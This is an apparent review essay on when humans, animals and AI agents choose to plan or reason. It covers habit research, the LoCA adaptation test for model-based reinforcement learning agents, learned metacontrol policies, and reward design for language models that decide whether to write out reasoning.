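A habit may contain no value, outdated or otherwise. In *Habits without Values*, Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019) model habits that grow stronger simply because the agent has recently performed the action. According to *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task*, Edward Thorndike proposed more than a century ago that people tend to repeat previous actions regardless of reward.

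The two kinds of habit respond differently to experience. Suppose the driver turns left towards the closed bridge on five evenings in a row. If her habit rests on a cached value, she will soon stop, because each late arrival lowers that value, but if it rests on repetition, each turn strengthens it. Shenhav draws the same contrast in The Brown Daily Herald's *Study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019), saying that if habits were mainly based on value, relearning the value of an outcome should be enough to change them.

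On this account, how long a habit persists depends on how often the agent has performed the action, even when the rewards are the same. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* (Nebe, Kretzschmar et al., 2024) tested this in people by varying how often they made a response independently of its value. People who had chosen a response more often during training later had a stronger habit. This kind of habit was only weakly related to the usual measures, which are based on the assumption that habits depend on value.

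Miller and colleagues' model still has an arbitrator that divides control between habits and goals. According to Zhang and colleagues, the arbitrator bases this division on how much the habits differ in strength and how much outcomes depend on the agent's actions. It does not record whether planning has helped.

Zhang and colleagues do without an arbitrator. In their model, a preference for each action builds up over time, and the agent performs the first action whose preference reaches a threshold. Habits determine where the preferences start:

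$$P_0 = \theta H$$

Here $H$ is the strength of each habit, which depends only on how often the agent has chosen the action, and $\theta$ sets how much habits count. From then on, the agent considers its goals one at a time, and its preference for each action grows according to how well the action serves that goal.

Zhang and colleagues mention a driver who takes her usual turn although she knows that construction has blocked the road. Suppose she takes whichever route first reaches a threshold number of points. The usual turn starts at 8 points and gains 1 per step, while the detour starts at 0 and gains 3. With a threshold of 10, she takes the usual turn after two steps, when the detour has only 6 points. With a threshold of 20, she takes the detour after seven steps. The full model also includes decay and competition between the actions. The driver considers her goals and values the detour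 correctly in both cases. With the lower threshold, she takes the wrong road because she acts too soon, and her error doesn't involve any estimate of the value of planning.

*Hierarchical Action Control* cites an experiment that is hard to explain if habits have no values. Rats learned two sequences of actions, each of which led to a different food. When one food lost its value, the rats performed the individual actions as often as before but performed the sequence that led to that food less often. If the sequences were habits without values, the rats should have kept performing both. They seem to have chosen between whole sequences by considering the food each led to. An experimenter who counted only individual actions would have concluded that the rats weren't planning.

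An outdated action may also persist because its outcome has not lost enough value to disrupt it. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) reviews experiments in which a cue associated with a reward prompts the action that used to earn it. Mild devaluation, such as letting someone eat their fill of a food, did not affect these actions, but strong and complete devaluation substantially disrupted them.

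### Planning with the wrong situation in mind

The rats may even have been planning all along. *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice* (Garrett, Allan and Daw, 2023) simulates an animal that has no habits and plans every action. The animal sorts its experiences into situations and learns a separate model of the world for each. If it concludes that pellets make it ill only when the lever is absent, pellets are still good in the model it uses when the lever is present, so it keeps pressing.

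The simulated animals had either 30 or 60 trials at the lever before the pellets began to make them ill. After 30 trials, most attributed the illness to the situation they already knew and updated their model of it, so they pressed less. After 60, the illness contradicted a longer record of good pellets, so they tended to attribute it to a new situation. Their old model stayed intact, and they pressed about as much as the simulated control group. These animals still refused pellets offered without a lever. Garrett and colleagues explain that this test resembles the occasions when the animals became ill, because the lever was absent then too.

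The standard check is therefore weaker than it looks, because a rat that refuses the food has learned about the illness but may not use that knowledge when it decides whether to press the lever.

This account predicts that an animal's lever pressing depends on where it became ill. Experiments with real rats support this. Rats that became ill in the chamber with the lever pressed less, while rats that became ill in a different chamber kept pressing. Both groups had the same training at the lever, and so the same opportunity to learn whether planning is worthwhile there. A learned metacontrol policy therefore does not explain the difference.

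Garrett and colleagues admit that their model fits some other results less well. In some experiments, the animal eats its fill of a food to devalue it. It should notice at the lever that it is full and be less inclined to press. In others, the lever is changed so that pressing no longer makes food more likely. If the animal took this for a new situation, it would start with no expectation that pressing brings food and would press less, whereas a habit would persist. Garrett and colleagues think that animals probably also rely on habits, and that persistent pressing may have several causes.

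### The Local Change Adaptation test

Researchers can look inside an artificial agent to find out which part is out of date. *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) adapts the logic of the animal experiments into a test called Local Change Adaptation, or LoCA. The agent moves around an environment with two goals, T1 and T2, at opposite ends.

1. The agent trains from starting points all over the environment. T1 pays 4 and T2 pays 2, so from most places it should head for T1.
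2. The reward at T1 drops to 1. The agent now starts only in a small zone around T1 that it can't leave, so it experiences the new reward but nothing else.
3. The agent starts from elsewhere. It should now head for T2, although it has never made that journey under the new conditions.

As with the closed bridge, an agent that plans with an accurate model can get the third step right on the first attempt, but a model-free agent generally can't.

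In the original version, the agent goes on training during the third step, and van Seijen and colleagues measure how much it fails before it reliably reaches T2. If $f_i$ is the share of attempts in test $i$ that reach T2 in time, and $\Delta$ is the number of training steps between tests, the score is

$$\text{LoCA regret} = \sum_i (1 - f_i)\,\Delta$$

An agent that failed every attempt for 1,000 training steps and then always succeeded would score 1,000. On a small grid, an agent that planned thoroughly with its learned model scored 0, even when it had learned the model slowly. Sarsa, a standard model-free algorithm, scored about 14,900.

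Van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero, a program that had achieved record results on Atari video games. They used a version of Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car has to build up momentum to climb a hill. With the best settings they tried, MuZero scored 2,240, against 7,300 for Sarsa, an agent without a model. Lower scores mean faster adaptation, so MuZero adapted faster than Sarsa but was still well short of the ideal score of 0.

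MuZero searches through possible futures before every action, so its failure can't come from a decision not to plan. Van Seijen and colleagues also increased its search from 50 to 100 simulated continuations per action, and the results hardly changed.

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, simplified the test. They checked whether an agent could reach near-optimal performance across the whole environment while still training only in the zone around T1. They applied this version to PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn a model of the world from camera images. The agents controlled a two-part arm that had to reach one of two targets. Both learned the original task but failed to adapt to the change.

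### Where the outdated part sits

MuZero searches only a limited number of steps ahead, then relies on a cached value, which is a learned estimate of the reward still to come. The driver would do something similar if she compared routes for the next five junctions but relied on memory for the rest of the journey. In Mountain Car, the goals were 80 to 120 steps away, so most of the path probably lay beyond the search.

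MuZero updates its cached values using targets that it calculated and stored when it visited each place. While it trains only near T1, it calculates no new targets for the rest of the environment, so it keeps using the old ones there. Wan and colleagues believe this is partly why MuZero adapts poorly, though they didn't test the explanation by changing MuZero itself.

They did show in a simple grid that this kind of flaw is enough to cause failure. They compared three planners that learned the original task about equally well:

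- The first updated its values for randomly chosen places all over the grid, and it adapted to the change.
- The second updated only the value of the place where it was, so the values outside the zone around T1 stayed as they were. It failed.
- The third had a model that predicted where it would be two steps later, given only its next action. It had learned this model while heading for T1, so the predictions assumed that the second step would also lead towards T1. It failed too.

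Both failing planners did worse than Sarsa, which still went to T1 and collected the reduced reward of 1, while the planners mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. An outdated component can therefore produce behaviour that doesn't look like a habit.

The problem with PlaNet and DreamerV2 was in their world models. Both agents store past experience in a replay buffer and keep retraining their models on samples from it. When the buffer still contained experience from before the change, the models overestimated the reward at T1. When Wan and colleagues cleared it first, the models learned the correct reward at T1 but forgot the rewards everywhere else. Neural networks often lose what they learned earlier when they train only on new data, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

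PlaNet uses its model to compare thousands of possible action sequences as it acts, so like MuZero, it plans whether or not planning helps. DreamerV2 uses its model during training to predict the results of its actions, and learns a reactive policy from those predictions. It then acts by following this policy without planning, but this isn't a decision against planning, because DreamerV2 has no way to choose whether to plan.

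### Repairing the memory

Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, changed only which experiences the agent discards. An ordinary buffer drops its oldest samples when it is full, wherever they came from, but theirs drops an old sample only when enough newer ones exist from nearby. New experience of T1 therefore replaces old experience of T1 and leaves everything else in place. The agent judges which places are close together by first moving around at random and learning which ones it can reach from each other in a single step.

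With this buffer, both PlaNet and DreamerV2 adapted and came close to the best possible performance. DreamerV2's predictions show why:

| Replay buffer | Predicted reward at T1 after the change (true value 1) | Predictions elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Large, ordinary | About 2.5 | Includes old data from the whole environment |
| Small, ordinary | About 1 | Reward at T2 forgotten |
| Local forgetting | About 1 | Sufficiently accurate |

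The predicted reward of 2.5 is halfway between the old reward of 4 and the new reward of 1, as we would expect if old and new samples counted equally. Because 2.5 is more than the 2 points available at T2, heading for T1 is the right choice given this model, and more planning would not change that. If the model simply averages its samples, more than two thirds of those from T1 must be new before the prediction falls below 2.

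This also explains why agents with very large ordinary buffers adapted and then got worse again in a small grid world. They adapted while most of their samples from T1 were new and they still had old samples from everywhere else, and they got worse once those old samples dropped out of the buffer.

The repair is good evidence about the cause, because Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues gave the agents no new rule about when to plan. But they tested only changes in reward, in environments that were easy to explore. For example, the arm needed only about 25 actions to reach a target. A closed road would be harder, because it also changes which places are close to each other.

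*Adaptive World Models* (Gospodinov, Shaj and colleagues, 2024) tested the original Dreamer on simulated bodies whose goals kept changing, such as a runner whose target speed varied at random. Dreamer failed whenever the goals changed. A version that inferred the current task from its recent experience largely overcame this failure. Dreamer needed to tell situations apart, whereas Garrett and colleagues' simulated rats went wrong because they divided their experience into separate situations.

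MuZero, PlaNet and the Dreamer agents in these tests date from 2019 and 2020, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, and we can't infer from them how current world-model agents would perform. The results do show that an agent can plan constantly and still act on outdated information.

### Making the agent plan

One way to separate these causes is to let the agent decide for itself when to plan after a change, then make it plan before every choice and see whether its choices improve. For an artificial agent, this means running the planner at every step. In the driver's case, the experimenter could ask her to compare three routes before she starts the car.

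If her choices improve, her map was good enough but she wasn't using it. If they don't, the problem is in the map or in how she plans. Doubling MuZero's search is close to this test, except that MuZero was already planning before the change. It didn't improve, which suggests that the problem is in its model or in how it plans.

An improvement doesn't prove that the driver had undervalued planning. Confident cached values would produce the same result, and so might a strong habit if being made to plan also gives her more time. The question about routes might also remind her that the bridge is closed. An experimenter must also check that the better choices are worth the time and effort of planning.

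To identify a learned metacontrol policy, the experimenter also has to vary what agents have learned about planning while keeping everything else the same. Two groups could practise the same action equally often for the same rewards, while on other trials in the same setting one group learns that planning is worth the effort and the other learns that it isn't. If the second group then adapts more slowly to a change, and the difference disappears when both groups have to plan, the most likely cause is a low estimate of the value of planning.

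| Cause of the outdated behaviour | What happens if the agent has to plan | Another observation that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| A learned metacontrol policy that undervalues planning | Its choices improve at once | Agents with equal practice at the action adapt at different speeds, depending on whether planning has paid off for them |
| Cached values that look certain | Its choices improve at once | The agent keeps planning if two options are equally good, but stops if one is clearly better |
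| A habit without values | Its choices improve if it takes long enough to overcome the habit | The behaviour depends on how often the agent has repeated the action, not on what it earned |
| Planning with a model of the wrong situation | No improvement | The agent adapts if it learns of the change in the place where it later has to choose |
| Outdated cached values at the end of a search, as Wan and colleagues suspect in MuZero | No improvement unless the search reaches the changed reward | The agent adapts once it recalculates its stored values |
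| An outdated or partly forgotten model, as in PlaNet and DreamerV2 | No improvement | The model predicts the wrong rewards, and the agent adapts once it trains on better data |

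## Simulated agents that learn when to plan

MuZero and PlaNet plan before every action, so their failure to adapt to a local change is not evidence about how an agent learns whether to plan. Studying that requires artificial agents that can either plan or act immediately and that learn from experience which to do, and researchers have built several. Researchers can check what such an agent knows, set the penalty for planning, and measure how much reward the agent would have received with a different rule for when to plan.

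### When to stop simulating

Hamrick, Ballard and colleagues (2017), in *Metacontrol for Adaptive Imagination-Based Optimization*, trained an early agent of this kind to steer a spaceship. The ship had to meet its mothership after exactly 11 time steps, but it had only enough fuel to fire its thrusters once, and the gravity of one to five planets bent its path. Before firing, the agent could propose a thrust, simulate the result with an internal model and use the outcome to improve its proposal. It could do this up to ten times. After each round, a metacontrol policy decided whether to fire or simulate again, and in some versions it also chose between two models. The agent learned this policy by REINFORCE, with the aim of minimizing

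$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{miss}} + N\tau$$

where $L_{\text{miss}}$ is the penalty for missing the mothership, $N$ is the number of simulations and $\tau$ is the cost of each. With two models, each simulation has the cost of the model it uses.

With five planets, an agent that fired immediately had an average penalty of 0.583, and the best fixed number of simulations with a learned model reduced this to 0.117. The metacontrol policy did better still when each simulation added to the total loss, because it ran more simulations in difficult scenes and fewer in easy ones. Its total loss was typically 11 per cent lower than that of the best fixed number with the same added loss per simulation, and 15 per cent lower when the agent had a perfect simulator. When the policy had two models to choose from, it usually picked the more accurate one, but only 9 per cent of these versions beat the best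 fixed number of simulations.

Early in training, the part of the agent that proposes thrusts is still poor, so simulating helps little and the policy can learn to always fire immediately. To prevent this, Hamrick and colleagues gave the policy a bonus for keeping its choices varied. But the agent still ran some simulations even when the penalty for simulating was so high that it should always have fired immediately. They attribute these unnecessary simulations to the bonus.

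These agents never faced a shift, because the test scenes came from the same generator as the training scenes and a separate policy was trained for each cost. Changing the number of planets between training and testing could have created one. With one or two planets, more than two or three simulations hardly helped, but with four or five, performance kept improving until at least the fifth simulation. A policy trained on one planet might therefore stop too soon in scenes with five. To confirm this, the experimenter would have to make the agent continue and check whether further simulations still improve its aim, since its model and proposals would also come from training on one planet.

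### A reactive policy and three lengths of plan

The spaceship fires only once, but Labiosa and Hanna study agents that take many actions in a row and must keep deciding whether to plan. Each time, the agent can take a single action from its reactive policy, or it can make a short, medium or long plan and carry it out to the end. In three of their five environments, these plans are 5, 10 and 15 moves long.

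Each move takes one unit of time. Planning adds $\alpha$ units for every move in the plan, so a plan of $k$ moves takes

$$(1+\alpha)\,k$$

units in all. In the main experiments $\alpha$ is 0.5, and a plan of 10 moves takes 15 units. It is worthwhile only if the reactive policy would need more than 15 moves to get equally far. An agent's return is its total time with a minus sign, so returns closer to zero are better.

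Each environment contains 20 tasks, which differ in where the objects, the start and the goal are. The reactive policy learned ten of them by imitating the planner and never practised the other ten. The metacontrol policy then learned by trial and error when to rely on the reactive policy.

| Environment | Task | Learned metacontrol policy | Best fixed strategy | Reactive policy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
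| Box Push | Push three boxes onto targets | −24.3 | −44.7 (medium plans) | −133.0 |
| DoorKey | Fetch a key, unlock a door and walk to the goal | −25.1 | −27.2 (medium plans) | −135.2 |
| Fetch | Move a robot arm around obstacles | −12.2 | −30.0 (long plans) | −132.4 |
| Maze | Find the way to a goal on a grid | −19.3 | −24.5 (long plans) | −56.2 |
| Navigation | Steer freely past objects to a goal | −39.6 | −41.2 (short plans) | −140.8 |

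The learned policy beat every fixed strategy in every environment. It saved 4 per cent of the time in Navigation and 8 per cent in DoorKey, but 46 per cent in Box Push and 59 per cent in Fetch. The two large savings can't come only from skipping unnecessary planning. Planning takes a third of the time when an agent carries out a whole plan, so skipping it saves about a third at most, or somewhat more if the agent reaches the goal partway through a plan. The fixed strategies must also have made bad moves or failed outright. In Box Push, for example, an agent that always made long plans scored −59.8, worse than one that always made medium plans, even though long plans extend further ahead. The learned policy did well there with a mixture of long plans and reactive moves.

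Labiosa and Hanna compare their policy only with agents that always do the same thing, not with a simple rule such as "plan whenever the reactive policy is very uncertain". So we know that switching helps in these environments, but not how much of the benefit depends on learning when to switch.

If the policy reacted in familiar tasks and planned in the others, about half its choices should be reactive, averaged over tasks. The share was 44 per cent in Box Push and 51 per cent in Maze. It was only 24 per cent in DoorKey and 20 per cent in Navigation, where the policy seems to have planned in familiar tasks as well. This could be over-planning, or the reactive policy may have been weak even in the tasks it had practised.

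### What the metacontrol policy can observe

The spaceship's metacontrol policy received a full description of the scene. Labiosa and Hanna withhold the raw situation from theirs, partly because a situation that is new to the reactive policy would also be new to the metacontrol policy. They also want the input to reflect how good the reactive policy is now, since it may improve with practice. A metacontrol policy that had learned to plan in a particular maze might keep planning there after the reactive policy had mastered it. Finally, the input must be available without any search, or the agent would lose the time it saves by reacting.

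The metacontrol policy therefore receives only the reactive policy's uncertainty, the distance to the goal and its own previous choice. It receives these for the current decision and the three before it, so it can also detect a lack of progress.

To measure uncertainty, Labiosa and Hanna train four copies of the reactive policy. Where movement is continuous, each copy $i$ proposes a movement $\mu_{i,j}$ in every direction $j$, and the score is the sum of the variances between copies:

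$$u(s) = \sum_j \operatorname{Var}_i\big[\mu_{i,j}\big]$$

Where the agent chooses from a list of actions, the score is the entropy of the average probability $\bar{P}(j)$ that the copies give to each action:

$$u(s) = -\sum_j \bar{P}(j)\,\ln \bar{P}(j)$$

If all four copies choose left with certainty, the score is 0. If two choose left and two choose right, each with certainty, it is 0.69. It is also 0.69 if every copy gives left and right equal probability, although the copies then agree and either move may be fine. So a high score doesn't always mean that the reactive policy needs help, and the policy can still be wrong when the score is low.

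Labiosa and Hanna tested which inputs matter by training more policies, each with one input removed. The last column below is calculated from their results for the individual environments.

| Input removed | Average return, all five environments | Box Push | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −24.1 | −24.3 | −24.1 |
| Distance to the goal | −25.7 | −20.9 | −26.9 |
| Previous choice | −27.0 | −36.3 | −24.6 |
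| Uncertainty | −36.8 | −73.9 | −27.6 |
| History | −43.5 | −110.7 | −26.8 |

Removing uncertainty or history hurts performance by far the most on average, mostly because of Box Push. In the other four environments, removing either one loses about 3 units of time, about as much as removing the distance. Labiosa and Hanna suggest that the history and the distance together let a policy estimate how reliable the reactive policy is, even without the uncertainty score. A policy that relies on signs of poor progress can detect a problem only after some bad moves. The agent can recover from those moves in most of these environments, but in Box Push it can't get a box back out of the wrong corner.

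The reasons for withholding the raw situation from the policy are plausible, but the ablations don't include a policy that receives it, so the experiments don't show how much it would help an agent.

### Changes during training

Labiosa and Hanna also varied the environments. The agent planned less when the reactive policy had practised more of the tasks, and didn't plan at all when the policy had practised all of them. The agent also planned less when planning took more time, though the mixture of short, medium and long plans stayed about the same. When Labiosa and Hanna added a little randomness to the agent's movements, reactive choices rose from about 45 to 70 per cent and long plans fell from about 20 to 5 per cent. This makes sense because the agent can't interrupt a plan, so its errors add up until the plan ends.

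They seem to have trained a new policy for each of these conditions, so their results, like those from the four versions of the spider maze, don't show what happens when a learner moves from one condition to another.

In one experiment, conditions did change while the agent was learning, because the reactive policy kept training on the planner's actions. As it improved, planning became less useful, and the agent gradually stopped planning in all three environments tested. Labiosa and Hanna attribute this to the uncertainty score, which fell as the reactive policy improved. But the metacontrol policy was still training, so it may also have learned a new rule. A metacontrol policy that adapted too slowly would have planned too much.

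A reactive policy that gets worse, perhaps because its networks forget what they learned earlier, is more relevant to under-planning. Labiosa and Hanna leave this case to future work. It could be harder for their agent to handle because the reactive policy trains only on actions that come from planning. Once the agent stops planning, it produces no new examples that could help the reactive policy recover.

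The main experiments include no shift for the metacontrol policy. Half the tasks were unfamiliar to the reactive policy, but Labiosa and Hanna mention none withheld from the metacontrol policy, which apparently trained on all 20. It therefore had plenty of opportunity to learn that planning helps when uncertainty is high. The planner also had a perfect model of an environment in which nothing moved while it was planning. This is convenient for testing metacontrol, because model errors can't be the reason for a bad choice, but it makes planning more reliable than it would be with an outdated model.

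### Networks that learn when and what to simulate

Other researchers have trained agents mainly to explain how people and animals decide to think. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) uses a recurrent network, whose internal activity carries information from one step to the next. The network has 20 seconds to find a hidden goal in a small maze and then return to it as often as possible from random starting points. Each move takes 0.4 seconds, but the network can instead spend 0.12 seconds simulating a path of up to eight moves. It draws these moves from its current policy and predicts their results with a model it has learned, so simulating gives it no new facts about the maze. If the simulated path reaches the goal, the network becomes more likely to follow it, and otherwise less likely.

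Jensen and colleagues trained the network on 8 million episodes and then fixed its weights. Since there are about 270 million possible combinations of walls and goals, most test mazes were new to it. In these tests, it earned fewer rewards when the researchers prevented it from simulating, and also when they let it simulate just as often but at random moments. So it had learned when to plan, and this carried over to new mazes of the same kind.

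Ninety-four people played the same game. Like the network, they thought longer when they were far from the goal and when they had just been moved to a new place. Across individual moves, their thinking time had a correlation of 0.19 with the network's probability of simulating and 0.27 with distance to the goal alone. When Jensen and colleagues controlled for distance, the network's correlation fell to 0.07, so most of it seems to arise because longer routes take more planning.

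Jensen and colleagues also compared the simulated paths with recordings from three rats. When a rat pauses, cells in its hippocampus sometimes fire in a sequence that corresponds to a path through the maze. These sequences, called replays, may be a form of planning. When a replay reached the goal, its first step matched the rat's next move about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for other replays. The rats may already have been about to go that way, so this doesn't prove that the replays guided them. The time the rats spent at the previous reward site was unrelated to their distance from the goal. Jensen and colleagues think this is because the rats had to wait there anyway and could plan without losing time. The recordings therefore provide little evidence about how rats weigh the time that planning takes.

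The networks simulated less as they gained experience, and small networks often simulated more than large ones. This is reasonable, since simulating helps less when a network can already choose a good move without it. But the most practiced agents, like the well-trained rats, therefore plan least just before any change.

In *Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (Chen, Callaway and colleagues, 2026), the network also learns which information to consider. It incurs a small penalty for each piece of information it requests, such as the value of a snack or the reward at a place in a maze, and chooses when to stop and act. In a choice between snacks, its requests resembled people's eye movements. The network and people both favoured items they had considered less, and with three snacks, both soon focused less on the worst. While the network was choosing, its activity alternated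 between representing the values of the different options, much as other researchers had found in recordings from the frontal cortex of macaques.

The network also learned the task in which people reveal amounts by looking at them. Like people, it concentrated on nearby locations and on paths that had been good so far. People also looked back to the previous location more often than chance would predict, but the network didn't. Part of the match was built in, because Chen and colleagues adjusted some training settings so that the network behaved about as randomly as the people and animals did. In this task, they also didn't let it look at a location before it had looked at the one leading to it.

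### A change of goals that the network had already practised

Another task in the same work comes close to a test of outdated values. People learned a loop of nine objects, including a taxi, and then received offers that each named a starting object, a feature that earned points and a feature that ended the journey. One offer might be to start at the taxi, collect animals and stop at the first red object, with each animal on the way earning 2 points and every other object losing 1. People had to accept or reject each offer, and could decide by going through the loop in their heads and adding up the points.

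During training, each starting object always came with the same two features, so people could simply have remembered nine answers. After the features changed, people faced 81 offers, 72 of them new, and received no feedback. The remembered answers would often have been wrong, but people could still be right if they went through the loop again.

Chen and colleagues trained their network on all 81 offers from the beginning to keep it from learning "a stereotyped strategy". It learned to go through the loop properly, and 97 per cent of its requests were for the next object. But no offer in the test was new to it. If they had trained it only on the original nine, it might have learned to answer from memory instead of simulating, and testing it on the other 72 would have shown whether it started to simulate again.

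For that test to be fair, the experimenters would also have to give the network the terms of the offer directly, and train it on enough different terms that it could interpret them. Without this change, the network can learn which objects earn points only by simulating. If it had stopped simulating, it would see the taxi as before and have no sign that the offer was different. Its old answer would then result from missing information, like that of a driver who hasn't heard about the bridge.

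### Which changes the inputs would reveal

Uncertainty and history are promising remedies for under-planning because both can change before the agent has relearned anything. How much they help should depend on what has changed in the environment. The predictions below, which Labiosa and Hanna haven't tested, follow from the design of their agent and assume that its metacontrol policy is no longer training.

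| Change after training | Uncertainty score | Distance and history | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent meets more situations that look unlike those the reactive policy has practised | Usually rises | May show poor progress | The agent plans more, as it should |
| A situation looks familiar, but the usual actions no longer work | Stays low | Show poor progress after a few moves | The agent plans too late |
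| Planning becomes cheaper | Unchanged | Unchanged | Under-planning |
| Planning becomes more expensive | Unchanged | Unchanged | Over-planning |

The first change is like the driver becoming a courier. Her habits don't give her a clear choice on unfamiliar streets, and that uncertainty prompts her to plan. The second is like the closed bridge. Four copies of her habits would all have her turn left at the church, because that was right on every evening she learned from. They would agree because of her long practice, whether or not the bridge was open. She would start to plan only when she noticed that she was getting no closer to home.

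Something similar seems to happen in Navigation. The reactive policy sometimes gets stuck on an object, and according to Labiosa and Hanna, the metacontrol policy seems to detect this and switch to planning. But the metacontrol policy had encountered this problem during training. After the environment changes, it might have to detect a lack of progress that looks different. And in tasks like Box Push, where the first wrong move can't be undone, even a policy that responds correctly to poor progress may respond too late.

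We can work out how the agent would respond to a change in the planning cost $\alpha$ without running it. Suppose the agent was trained at $\alpha = 0.5$, and its reactive policy needs 13 moves to cover what a plan would cover in 10. The plan takes 15 units, so reacting is better. If $\alpha$ falls to 0.1, the plan takes only 11 units. But $\alpha$ isn't an input to the metacontrol policy, so the policy's inputs and weights stay the same and the agent still reacts, which takes 2 units more than planning would. An agent trained at $\alpha = 0.1$ makes the opposite mistake when $\alpha$ rises to 0.5. It keeps planning, which takes 15 units, when it could react in 13.

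Jensen and colleagues' network has slightly more information, because its inputs include the time since the start of the episode. If simulating suddenly took half as long, that input would reflect the change. But simulating took the same time throughout training, so learning to detect such a change would not have improved the network's performance. It might if the time varied from one training episode to the next.

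### The missing experiment

We found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which researchers train a metacontrol policy, change the environment and then measure how much the agent plans, though one may exist. Labiosa and Hanna describe none in their survey of related work. They do mention methods for deciding when a plan is outdated and needs replacing, but those methods assume an agent that always plans.

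The simplest version would need hardly any new training, because Labiosa and Hanna already have policies that learned at different planning costs. They could test each policy at the costs the others learned with, and compare its return with that of the policy that learned at that cost. The planner, its model and the reactive policy would be the same in both cases, so any difference in return would come from the outdated metacontrol policy. Testing at both higher and lower costs would also show whether agents lose more when the planning cost rises or when it falls.

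Testing a closed road would take a little more work. The experimenter would block a route that the reactive policy had practised in a maze, leave the barrier out of that policy's input, and give the planner an accurate map. If the agent kept reacting, the experimenter could make it plan at every step. If it then did better, that would confirm that it could have found a way round by planning but had not planned.

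## Language models trained to decide when to reason

A language model can answer a question immediately or first write out a chain of reasoning, sometimes thousands of words long. Researchers now train models to make this choice themselves for each question, or at each step of a longer task. We can call this adaptive reasoning. The choice between answering immediately and reasoning first has the same structure as the choice between Labiosa and Hanna's reactive policy and their planner, although written reasoning isn't always planning. A model that multiplies two numbers digit by digit, for example, is reasoning but not working out the consequences of an action. Researchers usually measure how much computation reasoning takes by counting tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.

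### From examples to rewards

Training usually has two stages. In *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2026) first trained models to imitate about 600,000 mathematics solutions with written-out reasoning and another 600,000 without it, each beginning with a marker that showed which kind it was. This taught the models both ways of answering, but not when to use each. After this stage, the larger of two Qwen models, with 7 billion parameters, skipped reasoning on 45 per cent of the problems in an easy test and on 40 to 43 per cent in two much harder ones.

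The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem several times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the attempts with the highest rewards more likely. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, study a simple reward that favours short answers:

$$r = y - \frac{L}{L_{\max}}$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $L$ is the length of the reasoning, and $L_{\max}$ is the maximum length allowed.

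An invented example shows how this reward can teach a model to skip reasoning. Suppose that $L_{\max}$ is 10,000 tokens and reasoning always takes 2,000, so it costs 0.2. On easy problems the model is right either way, and reasoning has a net value of −0.2. On hard problems it is right only if it reasons, and the net value is +0.8. If the model can't tell the two kinds apart and a share $h$ of the problems is hard, the average net value of reasoning is

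$$N = 0.8h - 0.2(1-h) = h - 0.2$$

When 10 per cent of the training problems are hard, $N$ is −0.1 and the model learns to answer immediately. If users then bring it a mix in which half the problems are hard, $N$ rises to +0.3, but the model still answers immediately and gets half of the problems wrong.

A common training method makes this mistake more likely. Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same problem. It subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

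$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at an easy problem and reasons in two of them. If all eight are correct, the six direct answers each get a reward of 1 and the two reasoned ones 0.8, so $A_i$ is +0.58 for the direct answers and −1.73 for the reasoned ones. On a hard problem where only the two reasoned answers are correct, they each get 0.8 and the direct answers get 0, so $A_i$ is +1.73 for the reasoned answers and −0.58 for the direct ones.

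The two pushes are equally strong, even though reasoning gains four times as much on the hard problem as it loses on the easy one. The model in the example therefore learns to skip reasoning whenever most problems are easy, although reasoning is worthwhile as soon as more than 20 per cent are hard. A smaller penalty wouldn't help, because dividing by the standard deviation would produce exactly the same numbers if the penalty were 0.02 instead of 0.2. Xu and colleagues warn of the same problem, that training with such rewards suppresses correct reasoning because it scores below the group's average.

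A model that seldom reasons gets little evidence that it should. If it reasons in 2 per cent of attempts and makes eight attempts per problem, as in Xu and colleagues' training, it doesn't reason even once on 85 per cent of problems. The agent in the earlier worked example had the same problem, because it updated its estimate of the value of planning only when it planned.

Xu and colleagues fix this by rewarding correctness alone and then adding a small bonus for correct direct answers. When all eight attempts are correct, the reasoned ones now get zero instead of −1.73. They also multiply the training signal for the marker by ten, because thousands of other tokens dilute it in a long answer. Without this boost, the share of direct answers barely changed during training.

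A model that can tell easy problems from hard ones can avoid the trap by learning a different rule for each, though it would still apply the wrong rule to a hard problem that looks easy.

### Agents that learn when to plan

In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to play Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. The model reads a description of its surroundings and chooses one action at a time. It has to gather resources, make tools and fend off creatures, and it can earn 22 achievements. Before any action, it may write a new plan, which stays in its context until it writes another.

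Paglieri and colleagues identify three drawbacks of planning: it uses tokens, it delays action, and doing it too often causes instability. An agent that makes a new plan at every step may keep switching plans, so planning can make its actions worse even if it took no tokens or time.

The researchers first tested a 70-billion-parameter model without special training and told it how often to plan. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to decide for itself when to plan.

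| Model | When it plans | Average score | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, no special training | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Large, no special training | Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Large, no special training | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| Small, reinforcement learning only | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
| Small, reinforcement learning only | When it chooses | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| Small, examples and then reinforcement learning | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
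| Small, examples and then reinforcement learning | When it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

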